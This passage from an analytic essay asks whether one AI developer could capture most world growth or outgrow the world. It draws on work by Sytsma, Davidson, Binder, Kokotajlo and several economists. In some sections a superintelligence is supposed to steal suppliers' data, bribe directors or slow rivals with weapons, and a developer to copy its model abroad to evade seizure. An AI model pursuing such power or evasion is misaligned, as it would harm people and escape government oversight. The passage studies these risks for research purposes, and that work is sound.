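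Nordhaus's estimate is an average over many industries, and some innovators do far better. A company with a strong patent or a product that becomes more useful as more people use it can keep high profits for decades. A developer with no close competitor might do the same.

### Prices and profits in AI

AI developers have close competitors, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Customers who can wait that long don't have to pay much more than the cost of running an open-weight model, so the leading developer can charge high prices only for work where a few months' progress makes a large difference.

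This competition and better methods have made prices fall quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. In a short essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma recalls that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 appeared to match leading American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost.

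Developers have kept little of their revenue as profit, and Anthropic was still losing money on its operations in 2025. The chip designer Nvidia, by contrast, kept more than half of its revenue as profit in the financial year that ended in January 2025. So far, Nvidia has had more power over prices than the developers that buy its chips.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $5 billion in August 2025 to a reported $65 billion in July 2026. That $60 billion increase equals about 1.7 per cent of the $3.6 trillion that the world economy added in a year. Anthropic captured a smaller share of growth than this, because it paid much of the money to suppliers. Even by this generous measure, its revenue increase would have to be about 35 times as large to capture 60 per cent of growth.

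But this fraction has been rising fast. The same calculation for the previous year gives only 0.1 or 0.2 per cent. If it rose tenfold again, Anthropic would be capturing about 17 per cent of world growth, which no company has ever approached. This is arithmetically possible, but the developer would have to stop competitors from pushing prices down just when undercutting it was most profitable.

A developer might capture wealth faster than the world creates it if it stopped selling its best models and used them to run its own businesses. If it designed drugs, wrote software and gave legal advice itself, it could charge what those services are worth, instead of what competitors charge for access to a model. But it would have to enter one industry after another, buy the equipment each needs and win customers from existing companies, some of which would be using AI only a few months older.

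### A model of leads that feed on themselves

The discussion so far treats the captured fraction as fixed. That fraction could also grow, so that a developer that captured a little more this year could capture much more the next. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models this process for two competing economies, or "blocs". It defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that keeps widening until nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time. The definition concerns income, and Sytsma leaves open whether such an advantage would bring political or military dominance.

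The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- the technology gap, Δ*x*, or how much better the leader's AI is
- the deployment gap, Δ*z*, or how much more the leader uses AI in its economy
- the hardware gap, Δ*h*, or how much more computing capacity the leader has to run it

All the gaps are differences between logarithms. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

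One equation describes how each gap changes from year to year. For technology:

change in Δ*x* = *φ* + *λ<sub>x</sub>*Δ*x* + *β* × (the smaller of Δ*z* and Δ*h*)

Here *φ* is a temporary head start. The term *λ<sub>x</sub>* describes how the technology gap changes by itself. If it is negative, the follower catches up by copying the leader. If it is positive, the gap grows because better AI helps the leader build still better AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The last term represents learning by doing, in which a bloc that uses AI more widely collects data and experience that improve its AI. A bloc learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so this term depends on the smaller of the technology and hardware gaps.

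For deployment:

change in Δ*z* = *ξ* + *ρ*Δ*x* + *λ<sub>z</sub>*Δ*z* − *τ* × (any excess of Δ*z* over Δ*h*)

Better technology encourages wider use at a rate *ρ*. A negative *λ<sub>z</sub>* represents the follower catching up in adoption. The last term slows deployment when the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware allows.

For hardware:

change in Δ*h* = *ψ* + *μ*Δ*y* + *λ<sub>h</sub>*Δ*h*

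The income gap, Δ*y*, matters because a richer bloc can afford more chips and data centres. The parameter *μ* measures how strongly income affects hardware, and *λ<sub>h</sub>* is again a catch-up rate.

### Four cases and three ways to pull ahead

Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories. Sytsma considers four cases, which combine two speeds of investment in that capital with hardware either limiting deployment or not.

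| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | Technology and deployment can drive each other upward, and income follows at once | Hardware slows the leader, unless its income buys more hardware fast enough |
| Slow investment | Technology and deployment can still drive each other upward, but income follows later | Income, hardware and technology can build on one another gradually |

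The gap can widen without limit in all four cases. Slow investment delays this but does not prevent it.

An intelligence explosion is the simplest way for a leader to pull away. If technology gaps tend to close by themselves, the leader can still do so through a "development flywheel", in which use improves the technology and better technology brings more use. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

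*βρ* > *λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>*

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink at a rate of 20 per cent a year if left alone. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the gap widens forever if *β* and *ρ* are each even slightly above 0.2.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can pull away by spending its extra income on hardware that the follower cannot afford. This "hardware moat" forms, when investment is fast, if

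*βμ* > *λ<sub>x</sub>*(*λ<sub>h</sub>* + *μ*)

A shortage of chips can hurt the follower here, even though it also holds the leader back, because the richer bloc can always outbid the poorer one.

### How often did the gap reach a hundredfold?

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. He simulated each pair of blocs over 20 years and recorded whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If two blocs started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year to reach that gap in 20 years.

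| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
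| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how often the gap closed. In the simulations where the gap widened without reaching 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

These results depend heavily on the range chosen for one parameter, so they shouldn't be read as a 50 per cent chance of economic domination. Sytsma drew *λ<sub>x</sub>* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made it positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations. With the ranges he chose for the other parameters, a positive value guarantees that the gap will eventually widen without limit, so those simulations had to diverge by assumption.

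Of the 2,024 simulations in which the gap reached 100-fold, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. In another 80, the leader reached that gap through the hardware moat, and in only 2 through the development flywheel alone. Flywheels usually ran into a hardware shortage as deployment grew, and the leader's ability to buy hardware then mattered more.

About 1,500 simulations would have had no intelligence explosion. The gap closed in more than half of those and reached 100-fold in only 5 or 6 per cent. In simulations with an explosion, it reached 100-fold in nearly 80 per cent. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10 per cent chance, and accepts the rest of the model, should therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 per cent.

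The top of the range for *λ<sub>x</sub>* is also a guess based on other guesses. Sytsma supposed that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the general quality of technology, and that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra speed despite the follower's copying. If the follower could copy everything, the leader would get no explosion of its own, however fast AI improved.

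### Which interventions worked?

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" represents measures such as tight controls on advanced chips and limits on the leader's supply chains, which slow the leader's research, learning from use and hardware growth. "Ecosystem containment" represents measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. He applied each policy at three strengths to the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap without the policy. The table shows how often the policy prevented that gap within the 20 years, and how long it delayed the gap otherwise.

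| Policy and strength | Prevented, with an intelligence explosion | Average delay | Prevented, without one | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | None | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | None | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
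| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Denial worked well against a leader that was pulling ahead through hardware and income, but rarely against one whose AI was improving itself. Acting earlier helped in both situations. If the follower began early enough, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved an intelligence explosion. A follower would also have less time to respond to an explosion. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an explosion, though some took only three, and 14.5 years without one.

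These percentages depend on how strong Sytsma made the policies. Even strong denial lowers *λ<sub>x</sub>* by only 0.06, and *λ<sub>x</sub>* can be as high as 0.50 in the model, so denial could not have stopped most of the explosions. A policy of stealing or copying the leader's methods outright might do much better. The results for leaders without an explosion come from only about 80 simulations.

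### From two blocs to one company

Sytsma designed the model for rival blocs or countries, and several of its assumptions fit a company badly. He assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so workers' share of income, which he sets at 70 per cent, goes to whoever owns the AI. A bloc keeps that money whichever of its companies earns it, but a developer has to win it from competitors in its own country. He shows in an appendix that if AI replaces people only partly, additional AI adds less to income while human workers remain important, though a decisive advantage is still possible.

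Technology also seems to spread faster between companies than Sytsma assumes it does between blocs. At his fastest catch-up rate, a technology gap takes a little over two years to halve. Anthropic took only about a year to completely close the lead OpenAI gained by introducing reasoning models. Sytsma acknowledges that he also leaves out alliances and governments' wider responses, and that a follower might catch up faster as the gap grew, in which case the gap would stop widening at some large but finite size.

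The hardware moat, however, might be stronger for a company. Sytsma's blocs put at most about 10 per cent of their income into extra AI hardware. AI developers spend most of what they earn on computing and borrow or raise money to buy more, so a lead in revenue could turn into a lead in hardware much faster. This would require investors to favour the leader, but so far they have financed several developers at once.

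Starting size makes the largest difference. The two blocs begin with equal incomes, so a hundredfold gap leaves the leader with 99 per cent of the total. Anthropic starts with about 0.05 per cent of world output. If its output rose a hundredfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would be about 5 per cent, somewhat more than Germany's.

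## Could one company outgrow the rest of the world?

A company that produces 0.05 per cent of world output would have to double its output about eleven times to reach half of the world total, and more if everyone else grew in the meantime. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether an economy that led in AI could outgrow the others without attacking them. He mostly discusses countries, and considers a single company in an appendix. He doesn't discuss whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, which is a large omission because some of them have nuclear weapons.

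### When size brings speed

In recent history, countries have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow by the same percentage each year, one that starts eight times as large as the other will stay eight times as large.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this. At present a country can build more factories, but it cannot manufacture people to work in them. If AI and robots did the work, a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output and then more labour again. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would rise as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

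*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the economy's starting size, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is *k* times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose *k* is 0.001 and two economies start at 60 and 40. They initially grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year. After 16 years, the larger has reached 60 / (1 − 0.96), or 1,500, and the smaller has reached 40 / (1 − 0.64), or about 111.

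| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 8 | 115 | 59 | 66% |
| 12 | 214 | 77 | 74% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Most of the change comes at the end. Eight months later, the larger economy's output becomes infinite in the equation, so the equation can only describe a period of acceleration before some physical limit slows growth.

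The smaller economy is always eight years and four months behind the larger one, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway. A fixed delay means a larger gap in size when growth is faster. Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If both economies eventually double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader will be 128 times as large as its rival.

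### Trade and the need for half

Countries trade, however, so the equation may apply to a whole trading bloc rather than a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. With the same *k* and starting sizes of 25 and 75, the American share of world output would fall to about 1 per cent in 13 years.

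Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. It could then demand favourable terms of trade by threatening not to trade at all, since it would outgrow the others even without trade. A country with a quarter of world output cannot make that threat.

Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 73 per cent. The comparison is weak, because Britain took four centuries and started very small. Davidson's other candidate is a group of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, which already produces slightly more than half of world output.

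Even a bloc that large depends on foreign suppliers. Advanced chips, for example, pass through many countries during production, and a country that cut itself off would have to reinvent steps that others have spent decades perfecting. Davidson supposes that an abrupt end to trade would cut everyone's output to a third. A leader with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent of the smaller total, and if its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw gradually, without any fall in output.

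This reply depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, and everyone else's fell by half, from 40 to 20, the lead would be gone. The leader therefore needs to be larger than the others and less dependent on them than they are on it.

### Copying physical technology

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it. Japan, South Korea and China all grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing methods. Physical products are especially hard to protect, because a buyer can take a robot apart and study it.

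He also expects much of the new technology to be built abroad from the start. AI can provide the designs, but making the goods takes factories, machines, materials and, at first, human labor, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might instruct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, its German owners might keep most of the profit. One commenter doubted this, expecting superintelligent systems to coordinate on price instead of competing.

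A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop its own companies from making such sales. Each sale makes both the buyer and the seller richer, but the buyer's country also learns something from it, and the seller has no reason to take that into account. Davidson thinks a government might try this if a small group had seized power and wanted to dominate, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls to keep ahead of authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether either would succeed.

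A bloc that outgrows everyone else also sets a precedent that could be used against its own members. Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that members might take the risk anyway, share an ideology that held them together, or use AI to make binding promises. If the bloc is one country, its government can stop part of it from breaking away. Company owners have a similar protection, since a division cannot normally leave with its factories.

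### Resources in space

An economy could also grow by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest could have far more energy than the world uses now.

Taking resources in space might not help a country become dominant. If a country with 60 per cent of world output took 60 per cent of the solar system's resources, its share would stay the same. It would grow only if the first to arrive could keep others out, which Davidson considers plausible but uncertain. Space resources may matter more for making a temporary lead permanent. When technology eventually approaches its limits, followers will catch up in productivity, but not in energy or materials if the leader has already taken most of them.

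### From a country to a company

Davidson thinks a company outgrowing the rest of the world "isn't likely, but does seem surprisingly plausible". In his scenario, the company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI. It might do this by being the first to automate AI research, then using its better algorithms to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also sabotage competitors or lobby for rules that hold them back. It would have to keep its monopoly for months or years while fighting antitrust cases and making the government dependent on its services.

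By then, AI would do far more thinking than people do, so the company would control almost all of the world's cognitive labour. But it would still own very few of the world's factories, power stations and machines. It would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before another developer caught up.

A company has one advantage over a country in outgrowing the world, because it can decide as a single body which sales would teach others too much, while a government has to restrain thousands of competing firms. Davidson later asked in discussion why, if no single company outgrew the world, the winning group would be "American companies" rather than a mixture that included foreign firms with essential skills. Only deliberate trade restrictions would limit the group to American companies.

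### How quickly would the factories have to multiply?

The company would need machines that could build more machines, because it could not buy enough physical capital to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, based on world output of $100 trillion and a typical capital-to-output ratio of four to one. Even $1 trillion a year would buy very little of that.

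He first supposed that the company had $1 trillion of capital and nine months left before it lost its monopoly. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. He later suggested that the most plausible scenarios might involve a lead of about six months and $250 billion of capital. That is less than Anthropic has already promised to spend on computing, but starting with less capital and a shorter lead would require faster growth. Growing from $250 billion to $400 trillion would be a 1,600-fold increase, which takes between ten and eleven doublings.

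| Starting capital | Time available | Doublings needed | Time for each doubling | Final capital if it doubled once a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 8.6 | 32 days | $1.7 trillion |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 10.6 | 17 days | $0.35 trillion |

The last column matters because Davidson estimates that, soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, a company starting with $250 billion would need more than ten years to overtake the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world did not grow.

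In Davidson's revised scenario, robots double about once a month at first and then speed up. If the company's capital took 30 days to double the first time, and each later doubling took an eighth less time than the one before, the company would reach $400 trillion in six months. The tenth doubling would take nine days.

Davidson also moved the starting point of his analysis from when the company first builds AGI to when the burst of progress from AI improving its own software slows down, because that is when followers could reach a similar level. By then, the company would have far more capable AI and would have had more time to experiment with robots. This made him think the scenario more plausible, though he still thinks it probably won't happen.

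His remaining doubt concerns learning from production. Factories improve partly because people find out what goes wrong when they make things. If a follower gets equally good AI while the rest of the world still owns more capital, the rest of the world will make more things, learn more and improve faster. Davidson suggested modelling the rate at which physical technology improves as roughly

(*K*<sup>*a*</sup> × *C*<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

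where *K* is the physical capital an actor produces, *C* is its cognitive labour and *A* is its current technology. The exponents *a* and *b* add up to 1 and give the importance of each input, *λ* adjusts for the benefit of doing experiments one after another, and *β* reflects how much harder new ideas become to find.

Suppose a company has 100 times as much cognitive labour as the rest of the world but produces a hundredth as much capital. Suppose also that *λ* is 1 and both sides start with the same technology. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the company's technology improves as fast as everyone else's. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, because companies learn more by making things than by thinking about them, its technology improves only a fortieth as fast. Nobody has measured *a* for an economy run by superhuman AI.

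### What today's industry suggests

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast automated industry could grow without any new technology. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, started with the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter needs. He combined them with John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand by reinvesting everything it makes.

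He found that a fully automated economy could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months. The result fits Davidson's estimate well. Both growth rates are more than 20 times too slow for a company with a six-month lead and $250 billion to outgrow the rest of the world.

The early doublings would be slower still. Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double for the first time, because autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production might rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

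Robots are already fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of a worker who earns $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But that only covers the robot's price, and the factories, mines and power stations needed to make robots cost much more and take longer to build. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 AI chips into an old factory in Memphis in 122 days, which people in the industry considered astonishingly fast. A company on Davidson's revised schedule would have to double its capital seven times in that time.

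Today's production methods do not permanently limit how fast industry can grow. Duckweed, a tiny water plant, can double in about two days in good conditions, so very fast self-replication is physically possible. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses how industry might one day double every week. It describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally manufacturers build things atom by atom. To outgrow the rest of the world, a company would have to get through most of these stages while only months ahead of its competitors.

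Someone shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the EA Forum and objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is. Binder thinks it would be hard to prevent, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't.

His figures fit a slower contest between states better than one company outgrowing the world. At one doubling a year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, while a company with a six-month head start would produce only about 1.4 times as much as an otherwise equal competitor. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to build industry, since it might find large-scale construction easier to organise.

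### Could followers copy in time?

In their discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo argued that Davidson had made diffusion look too easy, because copying and spying both happen at human speed. If AI sped up one country's progress 100-fold, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart its products and learn to make them. By then the products would be obsolete. Spying would become harder too, because the important secrets would be held by AI systems in a data centre and no human employee would know them.

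Davidson replied that in an economy running 100 times as fast, goods would also reach other countries and come into use 100 times as fast. He saw no reason copying should speed up less than invention, since someone copying an invention starts with more clues than its inventor did.

Kokotajlo had in mind followers who were human engineers facing a superintelligence, while Davidson assumed that China's AI would be about six months behind America's and that European companies could use both. Kokotajlo accepted that followers with equally good AI might copy almost 100 times as fast as before. But he thought six months would be an enormous gap at such a time, so AI that far behind would speed up copying by between 1 and 100 times.

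Davidson then guessed that six months in a very fast transition would equal a millionfold difference in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). That might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He agreed that German companies using Chinese AI could plausibly be too slow to catch up.

He still had two reasons for doubt. First, followers might not be limited to inferior AI. If two American developers were level, competition could lead them to sell German firms the help they needed, though a developer with no close competitor could refuse. Second, followers might have time to recover later. Software progress must slow eventually, and if industry then took many years to transform, a country six months late with AI could still build most of its factories with systems as good as the leader's.

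Kokotajlo expected industry to change too quickly for that. He thought the two kinds of growth would overlap, and that a leader six months ahead would already own most capital, weighted by its usefulness for further growth. That is an easier target than half of $400 trillion, because it gives little weight to assets such as houses, which are valuable but can't build robots. He also expected the leader to use its months of superiority to slow its rivals down, through political manoeuvres or weapons.

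They therefore disagree more about speed than about principle. At 100 times the normal rate, 50 years of progress would fit into six months. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, six months would bring only one year of progress, and the followers in Davidson's argument would have plenty of time. Kokotajlo's argument applies to a future in which AI research has accelerated far more than that and one developer has stayed ahead throughout.

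### Could a supplier hold out?

Davidson also pointed out that the leader would need the skills and machines of existing firms to build quickly, and those firms might demand a large part of the profits. This difficulty affects a company more than a large country. His example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. If the leader were six months ahead, ASML could wait and work with a follower instead.

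The leader has to capture more than half of the world's growth, so ASML, TSMC, mining companies, power companies and tax authorities could stop it by keeping just half of that growth between them. Davidson noted that Germany could tax robots built on German soil, whoever owned them.

Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence would find a way around ASML. It could steal the company's data, buy the company, hire away its employees or bribe its directors. It could also offer ASML's suppliers enough money to sell to the leader, which could then build its own machines within six months. He considered ASML close to the hardest case, because many companies make robots, ordinary machinery and raw materials, and they would find it hard to bargain as a group.

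Davidson doubted that theft would be enough. ASML already guards against spies, and keeps important knowledge on machines with no internet connection and in its employees' heads. Going to ASML's suppliers would also take months, because ASML filled its factories with many years of their output. If capital has to double every 17 days, a three-month delay means losing more than five doublings, which would leave the company with about $10 trillion instead of $400 trillion. It could avoid part of this loss by using the chips it already had while it built other kinds of machinery.

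Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might prevent anyone else from building equally good AI for years. If so, ASML could not wait for a better offer. This makes the leader's monopoly on AI more important than its skill at manufacturing, because the monopoly determines both how long the leader has to build and how much its suppliers can charge.

### Why Kokotajlo thinks a small actor could win

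Kokotajlo went further than Davidson and argued that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it got superintelligence six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He first imagined Israel with 5 per cent of the world's compute and the United States with more than ten times as much, but decided that the United States would catch up too quickly. To keep the example, he assumed that the Americans needed six more months.

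He thought a company might manage this without a government's help. It would sell drugs, games, software and advice to the rest of the world, and spend the income on raw materials and human labour to build robots and factories that could soon expand by themselves. Its trading partners would get money and useful products, but not the means of production. Once the company's own industry was larger than the rest of the world's, it would no longer need income from sales.

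Customers could not use their earnings to buy machines as good as the company's own, because no one else would make them and the company would sell only second-best versions. The plan would fail if a competitor offered something nearly as good, or if suppliers and governments understood what they were helping to build.

Kokotajlo's fastest version relies on technology that nobody knows how to make. A superintelligence would first design tiny self-copying machines theoretically, then use the company's money to run the few necessary experiments, perhaps in thousands of laboratories at once. He put the chance of this working in under three months between 5 and 50 per cent, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5 per cent. However, according to a summary of Kokotajlo's interview with Luisa Rodriguez, physical embodiment and infrastructure are the main obstacle to AGI in data centres influencing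 the outside world.

A small actor would also have to turn its economic lead into control. Kokotajlo acknowledged that Israel would have to conquer territory or expand into space, since otherwise the rest of the world would eventually catch up. He expected this to be easy with weapons 50 years ahead of everyone else's. Davidson and MacAskill, considering a larger economic lead, similarly suggest that an actor with twice a rival's GDP could have technology 30 years ahead. This fits an economy that takes about 30 years to double, but only if the extra output comes from better technology. A country that is twice as rich because it has twice as many identical factories has no technological lead.

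### Economists who expect no explosion

Most economists do not expect growth on this scale. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year.

Respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance and expected American growth to reach only 3.5 per cent by 2050 if it happened. At that rate, an economy takes 20 years to double, and Davidson's leader with a 14-year head start would be only 1.6 times as large as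 its rival.

The economists mentioned slow adoption, ageing populations, regulation, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier inventions. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains the last of these using the work of the economist Charles Jones. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, cars, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet growth has not sped up.

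Jones attributes this to "weak links", the tasks that hold back production when everything else improves. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if AI could do certain tasks without limit:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup>

Here *s* is those tasks' share of the economy's costs. The elasticity *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If *σ* is low, a builder who has no bricks gains little from unlimited software.

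Workers receive about two-thirds of income, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, so *s* is one-third. By this calculation, if a company with a monopoly on cognitive labour charged enough to capture the entire gain, its share of the new total would be as follows.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Output after unlimited cognitive work | Largest share the company could capture |
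|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times as much | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as much | 33% |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times as much | 70% |

Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3, at which even a perfect monopoly on thinking would leave the company far short of half. This supports Davidson's claim that the company would also need most of the world's physical capital. But the calculation holds the amount of other work fixed, and output would rise further if office workers who lost their jobs moved into building and manufacturing. Binder argues that if people were needed for only one task in 20, they could all move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it.

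Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation and research speeding each other up. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

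The economists' models can produce explosive growth, but only after machines have taken over the last tasks that hold back output. Binder assumes that AGI will provide robots able to do these tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti expect automating them to take decades. Some economists are closer to Binder. Erdil and Besiroglu, cited by Karger and colleagues, put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even if AI can broadly replace human labour. Karger and colleagues also find that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon such AI will arrive.

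Even the growth in the fast simulation would give a company little help, because 10 per cent a year means doubling only every seven years. A developer could not keep a monopoly on AI for that long without extraordinary luck or a government's protection. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the weak links that delay growth also make some narrow capabilities more dangerous. A developer cannot cause explosive economic growth by excelling at one task, but someone who uses that capability to break one essential link, such as the financial system, can do a great deal of damage.

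## Would governments take over the developer, or the developer a government?

A developer close to outgrowing the world, or to crippling part of it, would still have its staff and computers on some government's territory. This gives some support to Christiano's view, in the comments on Grace's 2014 post, that a dominant firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's.

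Christiano compared two outcomes but did not say how likely confiscation was in absolute terms. A government might also leave a dominant firm alone, or come to rely on it so heavily that who formally owned it no longer mattered much.

### What a state can do, and how fast

States have many ways to restrain a company. They can tax it, sue it under antitrust law, require licences for its products, and control its exports or its supply of chips. In an emergency they can order it to serve the state first. They can also nationalise it, or send police and soldiers to its data centres.

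Even ordinary taxes could prevent a developer from becoming dominant. If a developer captured 60 per cent of the world's growth and governments took more than a sixth of that income, it would be left with less than the half it needs. The American federal tax on corporate profits is 21 per cent, which is more than a sixth, but since 2025 companies have been able to deduct most spending on equipment and domestic research immediately. A developer that reinvested everything would therefore owe little, and Congress would have to change the law while the company was growing for the tax to hold it back.

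Antitrust law is too slow to stop a lead measured in months. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. He limited Google's exclusive deals, including those for its Gemini AI app, but refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser.

Export controls work faster, and they give a government something to bargain with. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. China's government can move faster still. In November 2020 its regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to begin, and ten days after the company's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them.

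A government can seize a company in a day, though courts may reverse the seizure. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. President Wilson acted under a wartime law when he took control of the railways in December 1917, and the government ran them for more than two years.

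A government might get less use from a seized AI developer than from a seized steel mill. It could take the model, which is a set of computer files, but the staff might refuse to work for the government. With enough warning, the developer could also delete the model or copy it abroad. Engineers from other developers could probably run whatever the government managed to seize, so confiscation is easiest while several companies have similar skills.

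### The Pentagon and Anthropic

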